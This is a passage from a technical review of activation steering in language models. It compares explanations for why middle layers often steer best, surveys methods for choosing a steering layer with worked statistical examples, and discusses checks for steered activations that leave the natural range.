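Whether a change lasts also depends on its size. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over many steps, and changed the part of the activations that represents how far this process has got. Later layers corrected most of a change made at layer 6, but pushes towards extreme values survived. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that a change at layer 16 still had an orderly effect at layers 20, 24, 28 and 31. This fits the idea that changes in the middle last longer than early ones, although the paper did not test an early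 layer. Altering one token had only a limited effect on the processing of the next, so the paper recommends repeating the intervention throughout the answer.

The strongest evidence against rapid overwriting comes from Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They added function vectors, which prompt a model to do a task such as translation without worked examples, and then subtracted the same vector at a later layer $m$. This removes the vector itself but keeps every change it has caused so far:

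$$\left(h_m + \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m}\Delta_k\right) - \delta = h_m + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{m}\Delta_k.$$

One study tracked 14 vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Subtracting a vector eliminated its task-specific effect in every case, unless the subtraction came late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when the vector was subtracted at layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. The vectors must therefore have stayed in the residual stream for many layers, and later layers still depended on them.

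These results support the other half of the timing explanation. If the layers that use a vector lie in the second half of the network, adding it after them will have little effect. In a supplementary test, adding the vector only after the final layer did almost nothing. The researchers don't base their conclusions on that test, because the errors in a numerical check were about ten times the limit they had set.

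Shih and colleagues also found a case where an intervention must come before a particular layer. They trained a 28-layer model to track a state that depends on the order of a series of moves, and to write down the state after each move. At layer 12, they flipped one hidden bit in the activation of a written state, leaving the visible text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Under the first set, blocking a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. The change was no larger than the natural difference between two states, yet it lasted the ten layers to that link. The same change made after layer 22 would have come too late to pass through it.

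### Growing activations

Activations usually grow in norm with depth, so an added vector of fixed length is smaller relative to them in later layers. At GPT-2 XL's rate of growth, its relative size halves roughly every 16 layers. If growth alone determined the effect, the effect should fall steadily from the first layer onwards, so growth alone can't explain a peak in the middle. Late layers should also respond as strongly as earlier ones once researchers scale the vector to the activations.

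It also applies to fewer studies than one might expect. A difference between average activations tends to get longer as the activations do, so using each layer's own vector at its natural length partly corrects for their growth. The problem is greatest when researchers use one layer's vector at other layers, or scale every direction to a standard length and use the same coefficient at every layer.

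Rajaram and colleagues seem to have found the predicted decline when they steered image tokens. But setting those tokens' activations to zero also stopped mattering after layer 12. Zeroing changes activations by 100% of their length at any depth, so growth in length can't explain that result. The more likely cause is that the model no longer uses the image tokens after that layer.

Growth is also too slow to explain the steep drop that Panickssery and colleagues saw when they moved one vector to later layers of Llama 2. Growth probably weakens late interventions somewhat, and it can badly distort comparisons between distant layers.

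### Forgiving geometry

In several language models, the path that activations follow from token to token is straightest in the middle layers. Steering that pushes activations in a straight line may therefore be more likely there to produce activations that the later layers can handle. If so, the middle layers should tolerate larger pushes before the text breaks down, with fewer side effects. Within a layer, steering should also work better on tokens where the path is straight than on tokens where it bends.

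King and colleagues' pushes in the middle layers provide some support, because they changed the model's uncertainty while largely preserving the order of its candidate words. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, the strength that brought the activations closest to their target at layer 16 was also about the best when measured at the later layers, so the change apparently kept its meaning on the way to the output.

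Side effects can be orderly too. When Bigelow and colleagues steered a model towards sadness, its ratings for anger rose and its ratings for happiness fell. They mapped emotions using the model's ratings, and the closeness of two emotions on the map correlated at 0.65 with how much steering one shifted the other. This is what one would expect if the geometry is meaningful, but the study did not compare the effect at different depths.

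Tolerance does not always help someone who wants to change a model. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) compared the activations for 150 short prompts in three small models. In the middle-to-late layers, prompts from the same category, such as animals or vehicles, moved closer together relative to other prompts. The researchers liken this to an attractor, a state towards which nearby states move. An attractor would limit the damage from a clumsy intervention, but it would also undo the intended change. Their index of this clustering subtracts one average distance from another without dividing by the length of the activations, so it can also rise because activations grow with depth.

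Another experiment by Shih and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this explanation. They gave a model worked examples of a task with the answers shuffled, and at one layer replaced the last token's activation with the one from a correct prompt. This change was as natural as possible, since the model itself had produced the new activation. They compared it with making the same replacement after every remaining layer. The single replacement gave less than 2% of the benefit of the repeated one. In Qwen, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts and gave 54% of the repeated replacement's benefit. In Llama, they were 26 times as long and gave 82%. When the researchers shrank the vectors to the natural length, they had almost no effect.

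So an activation that the model can interpret isn't enough to change its answer, and a push that does change it can lie far outside the natural range. Both tests used layers about a quarter of the way through the network, so the middle could be different. The correct activation may also have contained little about the task at that point. That would fit the location of the attention heads that supplied the function vectors, which were at layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well after the layers where the researchers replaced the activation.

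### Where researchers look

Once a few papers report good results in the middle layers, later researchers have a reason to start there. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on new facts, which made the models worse at recalling facts they had learned before. They then recovered some of this knowledge by steering with single features from sparse autoencoders. They collected activations and steered only at the middle layer of each model, citing earlier work that places factual associations there. Steering there worked, but they did not test whether another layer works better. Their reason for choosing the middle layer is also weaker than it looks, because in Hase and colleagues' tests, the location of a fact was a poor predictor of the best place to edit it.

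The available tools also limit the choice of layer. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features requires an autoencoder trained for that layer. Some tools are also designed to favour a certain depth. The score that Batra and colleagues use to choose a layer without labelled data includes a bonus that is largest four fifths of the way through the network. In their tests, the chosen layer beat the last layer by 1.20 points on average. Removing the bonus reduced the gain to 0.73 points, and doubling it reduced the gain further, to 0.38.

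Choosing the layer after seeing the results exaggerates the peak. Suppose all 32 layers of a model are equally good, and each measurement has a standard error of 5 points. The layer with the highest score will on average score about 10 points above a typical layer. But it could be any of the 32, so noise alone doesn't favour the middle. It does so only if researchers also test mostly middle layers or choose their steering strengths there, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* did.

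Habit doesn't fully explain the peak, which persisted when researchers tested every layer. In the Llama 2 sweeps, it was at about 0.4 of the depth. It also appeared when Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for every layer, although many layers in their Qwen model were nearly as good as the best one. Habit probably still makes the peak look sharper and more general than it is.

### Tests that tell the explanations apart

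An ordinary sweep across layers can't distinguish these explanations, because content, the number of remaining layers, activation length and curvature all change with depth. Each test below holds something fixed so that two of the explanations predict different results.

| Test | One prediction | Another prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Add one vector, taken from a middle layer, at every layer | Content: early layers now work well | Timing: early layers still do badly |
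| Use the same relative size at every layer | Growth: late layers catch up | Timing: late layers stay weak |
| Compare models of different depth | Content: the best layer follows the content | Timing: the best layer leaves the same number of layers to go |
| Divide one push among several successive layers | Timing: an early change gains strength | Growth: it loses a little, since later additions count for less |
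| Compare straight and bent paths at one layer | Geometry: straight paths respond better | Timing or growth: no difference |
| Sweep every layer, with the method fixed in advance | Habit: the peak flattens | Content or timing: the peak remains |

Panickssery and colleagues ran the test in the first row when they moved their vector between layers. The vector still worked at some earlier layers, which favours the content explanation, although growth may have helped there. Its effect dropped sharply at later layers, which favours the timing explanation.

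Few researchers have steered every layer with a push of the same size relative to that layer's activations. Minder and colleagues came close, and the middle still worked best of the four depths they tested, so growth in activation size can't be the whole explanation. But they matched layers by how strongly each could be steered before the text became incoherent. A more direct test would push every layer by, say, 5%, 10% and 20% of its activation length, using one direction.

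In the Llama 2 sweeps, the best relative depth stayed about the same across models with different numbers of layers. The best layer therefore had more layers after it in deeper models: about 19 in the 32-layer model, 25 or 26 in the 40-layer model and about 48 in the 80-layer model. If a change only needed a certain number of layers to take effect, these figures would be similar. The results don't rule out that a change must come before particular layers, because those layers may also sit further along in a deeper model. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in width and the sweeps used a different vector at each layer.

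This test is cleaner with models of equal depth. OPT and Pythia both have 32 layers in the sizes that Cheng and colleagues studied, but intrinsic dimension peaks about ten layers later in OPT. If abstract content determines where steering works, steering for the same behaviour should also work best at a later layer in OPT. If only the number of remaining layers matters, it should work best at the same layer in both models.

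Researchers have repeated changes at successive layers, though mostly to make steering stronger. *CircuitSteer* (2026) adds a vector at several layers in a row to stop the activations from returning to their original course. Bigelow and colleagues showed that repetition can keep a change from fading, but adding a vector at eight layers also makes the total intervention much larger. To separate the effect of repetition from that of size, they would need to compare their result with eight smaller vectors whose lengths add up to that of the single vector, and with one large vector at layer 14.

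Shih and colleagues' repeated replacement of activations can't settle the question either. They also replaced the activation after the final layer, which determines the next token, so the model was almost certain to give the answer from the correct prompt. Stopping the replacements halfway through the network would show whether the later layers keep the change or undo it.

An experiment like King and colleagues', who pushed one token at a time, could easily also compare straight and bent paths. They reported how changes in curvature were related to changes in entropy, which leaves open whether tokens already on a straight path are easier to steer.

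Even a well-controlled sweep may compare different processes at different depths. Sinii and colleagues found that an early vector's effects were at right angles to the later layers' own vectors, which suggests that the early vector doesn't work by turning into a later one. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be at right angles to the originals, and neither did as well. If vectors at different layers improve the same maths score by different mechanisms, the size of the improvement at each layer depends partly on which mechanism is available there, and the results across layers need not have a single explanation.

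## How to choose the layer

A researcher can choose a good layer without knowing why it works, provided they compare the candidates fairly. If they look for the layer with the largest effect and only then measure side effects, they may end up with a strong but needlessly damaging intervention.

### The order of the steps

1. Fix the goal and the permitted side effects before running anything. A goal might be to raise the probability of a polite answer by 10 points while losing no more than 3 points on any of three ability tests.
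2. Choose candidate layers. In a small model this can be every layer. In a large one it can be every fourth layer, or the layers that a cheap predictor ranks highly. The published best depths vary too much with the target and the model to justify testing only the middle.
3. Tune the strength at each candidate until it reaches the goal. If a strength of 1 gives 8 points and a strength of 1.5 gives 14, a straight line between them suggests about 1.17 for 10 points, which a further run can check. Drop any layer that can't reach the goal while the text stays coherent.
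4. Compare the side effects at those strengths.
5. Freeze the layer and the strength, then test them once on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the choice. If they fail and the search resumes, the next choice needs fresh held-out data.

In symbols, let $\alpha_\ell$ be the smallest strength at which layer $\ell$ reaches the goal, and let $c_\ell(\alpha)$ be the loss of ability at strength $\alpha$. The choice is then

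$$\ell^* = \arg\min_\ell\; c_\ell(\alpha_\ell),$$

and if even the smallest loss exceeds the permitted one, the researcher should leave the model unsteered or change the goal.

### A two-stage sweep

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) followed most of these steps for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Raj built a difference-of-means vector for each behaviour at every layer, then rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average length. A strength of 1 therefore means adding a vector of the average length for that layer.

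The first stage steers every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 and finds the layer with the largest gap between the two results. The second stage takes the nine layers centred on that one and tests nine strengths at each, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each layer, Raj added the largest rise in the behaviour at any positive strength to the largest fall at any negative strength, and chose the layer with the highest total. In a 32-layer model this takes at most 136 steered runs per behaviour, compared with 256 for testing all eight non-zero strengths at every layer. However, the search can miss a layer that works well only at a strength of 2, because that layer can look poor in the first stage and fall outside the nine.

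The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, and 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5.

Only after choosing the layer did Raj measure ability, using MMLU, a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. A strength $\alpha$ was acceptable if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon,$$

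where $L_k$ is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on test $k$, and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted loss. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj took the one with the largest effect on the behaviour, or zero if no other strength qualified. Raj then froze the setting and repeated both kinds of test on new questions. The table covers 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering.

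| Permitted loss | Combinations with a non-zero strength | Passed both tests on new questions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Across all the frozen settings, steering shifted the probability of the chosen behaviour almost as much on new data (12.4 points) as on the data used for selection (12.5 points). At the strictest limit, most of the settings that failed did so on the ability tests. There, 23 of the 24 settings still changed the behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss of ability.

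Some of those failures are probably noise. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The true loss in accuracy is zero, but the confidence interval extends about 1 point in each direction, so the setting has roughly an even chance of failing a 1-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit is sensitive to sample size. Choosing the strongest acceptable setting makes failures more likely, because that setting is often close to the limit and a small chance drop in accuracy on new questions can put it over.

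Staying within the limit on three tests also didn't protect other abilities. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on encyclopaedia text rose by 6.6%. The maths result is rough because Raj used only 64 problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. Still, anyone who needs a model to do arithmetic should add it to the list in step 1.

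The procedure's main weakness is that it does not account for side effects when choosing a layer. If one layer shifts a behaviour by 15 points and its neighbour shifts it by 14 with half the side effects, Raj's rule selects the first. The rule also adds the effects of steering in both directions, although most users want only one. It therefore ranks a layer that can raise sycophancy by 20 points and lower it by 5 above one that can raise it by 10 and lower it by 12, even though the second is better for someone who wants less sycophancy.

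In another experiment, Raj steered towards one behaviour at seven depths, using a push equal to 20% of the average activation length, and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The average change was about 3.6 points at a relative depth of 0.42 and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. The depth with the largest side effects is close to the layers that the sweep chose in three of the four models. Those layers may still be the best choice if they reach the goal with a smaller push. Comparing layers at equal effect would show whether they do.

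### Predictors that need no steering

A sweep is slow when the model has to write full answers and a judge has to grade them. Several methods instead rank the layers using activations that researchers already collect to build a steering vector.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* uses the agreement between contrasting examples. For each of a concept's 500 contrasting pairs, the researchers record the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model starts to answer. They subtract one activation from the other, scale each difference $d_i$ to unit length, and average the cosine over all pairs of differences:

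$$A_\ell = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\hat d_i\cdot\hat d_j.$$

Three differences at angles of 0, 20 and 40 degrees have an average pairwise cosine of 0.88. If the angles are 0, 90 and 180 degrees, the average is −0.33, and no single direction represents the three well. With 500 differences there are 124,750 cosines to average, but scaling each difference to unit length, taking the mean and squaring its length gives almost the same number.

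The researchers then searched only the 15 layers with the highest agreement. They tested this on 20 concepts in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, giving an automatic search 50 trials to find a good layer and strength. Each trial's score averaged two grades out of 100, one for how strongly the text expressed the concept and one for coherence. Limiting the search to 15 layers reduced the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score it eventually found from 13.7 to 8.2, or about 40%. The final score changed by only 0.16 points on average.

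A researcher benefits from this only by stopping early, but after eight trials does not know what the best score will be. The restriction also noticeably lowered the score for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Most of these failures occurred where agreement at the end of the prompt and agreement during the answer followed unrelated patterns across the layers. A researcher can check for this before steering and, if so, widen the search.

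The same activations can help estimate roughly how many trials to plan for. The paper defines a concept's granularity as the average cosine between differences that share a question, divided by the average over all pairs of differences. If these averages are 0.6 and 0.4, the granularity is 1.5, which means the concept's direction changes from question to question. Concepts with higher granularity tended to need more trials (correlation 0.44) and to reach lower final scores (correlation −0.46).

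Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, combine agreement with separation. Their score for a layer is

$$S_\ell = D_\ell + C_\ell,$$

where $D_\ell$ measures how well the activations for the two kinds of example separate, and $C_\ell$ measures how consistently the individual differences point along the steering vector. The two can disagree. If every pair differs by exactly (1,0) but the activations within each group are spread over a range of 50, the differences are perfectly consistent and the groups still overlap almost completely.

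Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, compared LayerNavigator's choice of layer with the best layer from a full sweep. In their nine main comparisons for difference-of-means vectors, covering three behaviours in three models, LayerNavigator's choice was within two layers of the best in eight cases and 23 layers away in the ninth. It did worse with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. With those vectors, its choice was 7 to 16 layers off in Qwen3-14B and as many as 35 off in a larger Qwen model. Distance in layers is an imperfect measure of how much steering suffers, since a choice 23 layers away does little harm if both layers steer equally well.

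A related measure, the discriminability index $d'$, describes how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. It is usually defined as the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, so averages 6 apart with a spread of 2 give a $d'$ of 3. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that $d'$ reliably identifies the best steering layer.

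The rule that Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, propose gives a set of layers instead of a ranking. They build a difference-of-means vector for harmful and harmless prompts at every layer, and keep the one that has the highest average cosine with all the others. They then project the two groups' averages at each layer onto this common direction $\hat d$ and select the layers where the projections have opposite signs:

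$$(\mu^{+}_\ell\cdot\hat d)\,(\mu^{-}_\ell\cdot\hat d) < 0.$$

A layer with projections of 3 and −2 qualifies, while one with projections of 9 and 1 does not, even though its two groups are further apart. The rule depends on where zero lies, so adding the same vector to every activation at a layer could change whether the layer qualifies without changing the separation. Dang and Ngo's main experiments compare their whole steering method with other methods, so they don't show how closely the rule's choices match those from a sweep over layers.

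All these predictors measure how clearly a layer represents the contrast, and the clearest layer is often not the best one to steer. In Dang and Ngo's plots for Qwen2.5-7B, the two groups remain separate in late layers, although less strongly. It is safer to use a predictor to shortlist a few layers and then try steering at each.

### A different layer for each input

Steering every prompt at the same layer is a compromise if the best layer varies from prompt to prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, give the example of positive sentiment, which in a film review might depend on ideas about acting and in a restaurant review on ideas about flavour, and a model may form these ideas at different depths. They also construct a small network with four possible inputs and prove that two of them need steering at one layer and two at another.

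To see whether this happens in real models, they steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5-14B at every layer on 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question and layer, they used seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the log-odds of the desired answer. The slope is the question's steerability, and a negative slope means that steering backfires. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the best fixed layer in Llama 2 and 6.5 layers in Qwen. Using the best layer for every question would have raised average steerability by 55% in Llama 2 and 86% in Qwen.

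Running a full sweep for each new prompt is impractical, so Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer. For each training question, they recorded the best layer and used a separate text-embedding model to convert the question into a vector, which served as the network's input. With difference-of-means vectors, the results on test questions were as follows.

| Model | Layer | Average steerability | Share of questions where steering worked as intended |
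|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Fixed | 1.26 | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Predicted for each question | 1.50 | 84.6% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Fixed | 1.49 | 83.3% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Predicted for each question | 1.68 | 85.4% |

The gains of 19% and 12% are well short of what the best layers would have given. For Llama 2, the last column is more convincing evidence than the slope. A larger slope could just reflect a stronger intervention, which a fixed layer could match with a longer vector, but a longer vector usually still backfires on the same questions.

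Predicted layers kept their advantage when Gadgil and colleagues added text to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In Llama 2, they raised steerability from 1.14 to 1.67 when the user's message encouraged the behaviour, and from 1.03 to 1.17 when the message discouraged it. In a test with longer answers, steerability for safety in Llama 2 rose from about zero to 0.86, with no substantial loss of fluency or coherence according to a judge model. Gadgil and colleagues did not compare the side effects of fixed and predicted layers when both steered the behaviour equally.

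### Several layers for each input

Steering at several layers means choosing among many more combinations. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three layers, too many to test for most purposes. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026) tested them all in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no questions about six traits on Llama-3-8B and Aya-Expanse-8B. The answer that fits the trait is "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

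They compared this exhaustive search with a method that needs much less computation, which steers at each layer alone and picks the three layers with the largest individual effects. Over all the test questions, this method came within about 2.6 points of the exhaustive search for every trait. The steering vectors in the effective middle layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya, so one such layer can often substitute for another.

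Both methods require knowing the desired answer. For new questions, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network that takes an embedding of the question and predicts the effect of steering at each layer. Collecting its training data took 6,400 steered runs per trait, one for each of 200 questions at each of 32 layers. The table shows the increase in the probability of the desired answer, averaged over the six traits, when three layers are steered at full strength. It leaves out questions where the model already gave the desired answer a probability of at least 99%.

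| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every question | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on the training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| Predicted for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| One fixed set for "yes" and one for "no" | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Exhaustive search for each question, answer known | 32.5 | 21.7 |

Predicting the layers for each question gave 10.3 points more than LayerNavigator's fixed layers in Llama and 14.7 more in Aya. Averaged over traits, it recovered 93% of the gain from exhaustive search in Llama and 66% in Aya. But a good fixed set did about as well in Aya, so the advantage there comes more from the poor layers LayerNavigator selected than from adapting to each question. The Aya figures are uncertain because each trait had only 8 to 32 questions left after the exclusions.

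A simpler method used two fixed sets of layers, one for each desired answer, and a simple classifier chose between them by predicting whether that answer was "yes" or "no". This matched the question-by-question prediction in Llama and beat it in Aya, so most of the benefit came from knowing which answer to push towards. But finding the two sets by testing every combination took 155 times as many runs. When the researchers limited both approaches to 6,400 runs, the two fixed sets still did better in all 12 Aya comparisons but did worse in 8 of the 12 Llama comparisons.

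The classifier was right in 96.6% of cases. A program that can identify the desired answer to a yes-or-no question that often could give the answer itself, without any steering. Choosing layers this way will therefore be useful mainly if it also works for longer answers, but Nelwan and Wicaksono restrict their conclusions to "yes" and "no" answers.

Steering more layers also increases the total push. When they steered Llama at the four layers with the best average individual effects, each at full strength, the probability of the desired answer fell by 4.0 points on average and perplexity rose by 143. At half strength per layer, the probability rose by 10.1 points and perplexity by only 3. They also tried adding layers one at a time until the gain levelled off. This used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, and kept nearly all the benefit of steering three layers. In Llama, choosing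 layers this way added 76 milliseconds per prompt, and generating an answer took 2.3% longer than with LayerNavigator's fixed layers.

### When the selected layer moves

The choice of layer can depend on the exact wording of the examples used to build the steering vectors. Le and Le reworded these examples by replacing words with synonyms or altering characters, then ran LayerNavigator again. They report that the selected layer moved by up to 17 positions, although their table of averages over three kinds of rewording includes shifts of 20. An algorithm chose the rewordings to make steering fail while preserving the meaning, so ordinary typos would probably cause smaller shifts.

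The largest shifts came from vectors built by principal component analysis. For difference-of-means vectors, the average shifts in the nine main comparisons ranged from 0.7 to 6.7 layers. With these vectors, LayerNavigator's choice in Qwen3-14B moved by no more than 5 layers on average, but the distance between that choice and the best layer grew from 1 or 2 layers to between 9 and 17. So the best layer must have moved by at least 7 layers. This move may matter less than its size suggests, because steering worked much less well on the reworded questions, and when every layer performs poorly, small differences can decide which one comes first.

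The selected layer can also change when the wording stays the same. When Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated their measurements on the same questions, tiny numerical differences changed 3% of the selections but didn't affect the gain. They recommend checking whether a repeated experiment produces the same gain, rather than whether it selects the same layer. Researchers choosing a fixed layer can do a similar check by repeating the comparison on several reworded or resampled versions of the data. If the best layer varies between 15 and 18 and their scores are similar, any of them will do. If the best layer is sometimes 10 and sometimes 25, and each does badly when the other is best, a single fixed layer is a poor choice.

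### A worked choice

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher wants to make a 32-layer model more polite and will accept a loss of at most 3 points on a general ability test. They adjust the strength of the intervention at each of five layers until each produces the same gain in politeness, then measure the loss for each. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.5 points.

| Layer | Loss of ability | 95% interval | Extra loss compared with layer 16 | 95% interval |
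|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.0 | 5.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.1 to 5.9 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.5 to 3.5 | 1.0 | −0.4 to 2.4 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | – | – |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.8 | 0.3 | −1.1 to 1.7 |
| 24 | 5.0 | 4.0 to 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 to 4.9 |

Layers 8 and 24 are clearly worse than layer 16, so the researcher can drop them. Layers 16 and 20 differ by 0.3 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is

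$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.71,$$

which is more than twice the difference itself. Layer 20 could easily be the better of the two.

Layer 12 is not clearly worse than layer 16 either. If layers 12, 16 and 20 all had a true loss of 1.93 points, the average of their three results, noise alone would make the lowest result about 1.5 on average, which is what layer 16 scored. Its lead is therefore no evidence that its true loss is lower than the others', and that loss may be higher than 1.5. But the researcher still has a reason to set layer 12 aside, because its interval extends past the 3-point limit, while those for layers 16 and 20 stay within it.

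The researcher should also recheck the steering strengths. If the loss grows with the square of the strength, steering about 10% too strongly at layer 20 would explain the whole difference between 1.5 and 1.8. Before comparing the losses again, the researcher should confirm on more prompts that both layers produce the same gain in politeness. Layer 18 is also worth testing, since a smooth curve through the results for layers 12, 16 and 20 has its lowest point near layer 17.

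Using the same questions at every layer makes the comparison more precise, because a question that is hard to answer under steering at layer 16 is often hard at layer 20 too. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.71 to 0.32. Even then, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.3 points would take nearly nine times as many questions, compared with more than forty times as many if the errors were independent.

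For a limit of 3 points, that effort isn't worthwhile. The researcher can choose whichever of layers 16 and 20 holds up better on reworded prompts, fix its strength, and test it once on held-out questions. Neither layer would meet a limit of 2 points, because both intervals extend beyond it. If the estimates stayed the same, the researcher would need about four times as many questions to bring layer 16's interval within that limit, and 24 times as many for layer 20's.

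## How to check that the intervention did what was intended

Testing a fixed steering setting on new questions shows whether it reliably changes the target behaviour, but not how. An intervention can succeed by putting the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. It can also work in the first sentence of an answer and fail by the third. Researchers can look for signs of both problems.

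### Pathways that natural inputs never use

When researchers patch part of an activation and the network's answer changes from "cat" to "dog", they may conclude that the network uses this part to represent the animal. This inference assumes that the altered activation resembles one the network could have produced itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption often fails.

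Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (1,0) with the second coordinate of (0,1). Both points lie on the edge of the disc, but the combination, (1,1), is 1.41 from the centre, which puts it outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

They also measured the effect in language models using three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and distributed alignment search. The last method learns a rotation of the activations, then swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two runs. With all three methods, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than a second set of natural activations did.

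Such a difference is harmless if the later layers ignore it. But it can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason, as a small worked example in the paper shows. Each activation has four coordinates, which feed three units:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4). \end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the sum of the three units is above zero. Classes A and B each have two natural activations. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the B activations should turn them into A.

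| Activation | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 = (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 = (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 = (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes the network's answer to A for both B activations. But for B1, it does so through $u_3$, a unit that stays at zero for every natural activation. Someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the vector acts on B1 through the network's usual way of recognising A.

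Grant and colleagues point out that moving the steered activation to the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2 removes the effect. That test is less decisive than it seems, because a mixture of natural activations may not be natural itself. The nearest point here is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between two real A activations, and the network doesn't classify it as A either.

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network can also answer "C", and a number $v$ from the context raises the score for C. With steered B1, the network answers A when $v$ is below 0.75 and C when it is above. With a natural activation, it would answer C only once $v$ passed 1.25. A researcher who tested only contexts with a low $v$ would think the intervention was safe.

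As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of distributed alignment search. For each swap, they average natural activations that already have the intended properties. If $h^*$ is this average and $\hat h$ is the altered activation, the extra term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h^*).$$

In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the term that covered only the relevant dimensions reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and made the learned rotation work better on a separate group of classes.

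The term reduces harmless divergence along with the harmful kind, and it works only for interventions with trainable parameters, which a plain difference of means lacks. For other interventions, the paper proposes finding the natural activations of the target class nearest to the steered one, fitting a flat surface through them, and isolating the part of the steered activation that lies off this surface. If adding that part to natural activations changes the output, it may account for some of the intervention's effect. This check can still miss a change that appears only in untested contexts.

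*Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that the further steering pushes an activation outside the natural range, the less reliably the later layers decode it. A general loss of ability is therefore one sign that steering has pushed too far. But the absence of such a loss proves little, because steered B1 produces the intended answer with a score as high as that of any natural A activation.

### Leaving a curved set of activations

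Mixtures of natural activations are especially likely to be unnatural when the activations lie along a curve, as they did for Goodfire's simulated car. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering a language model in a straight line with manifold steering, which follows the curve.

They gave Llama 3.1 8B 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28. They reduced each activation to its 64 main dimensions and averaged the activations for questions with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day. The seven points form a rough loop, and the researchers drew a smooth closed curve through them. A single number $u$, the angle around the loop, gives a position on the curve, and $s(u)$ is the activation there. For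 a fraction $t$ of the way from one day to another, the two methods use

$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big).$$

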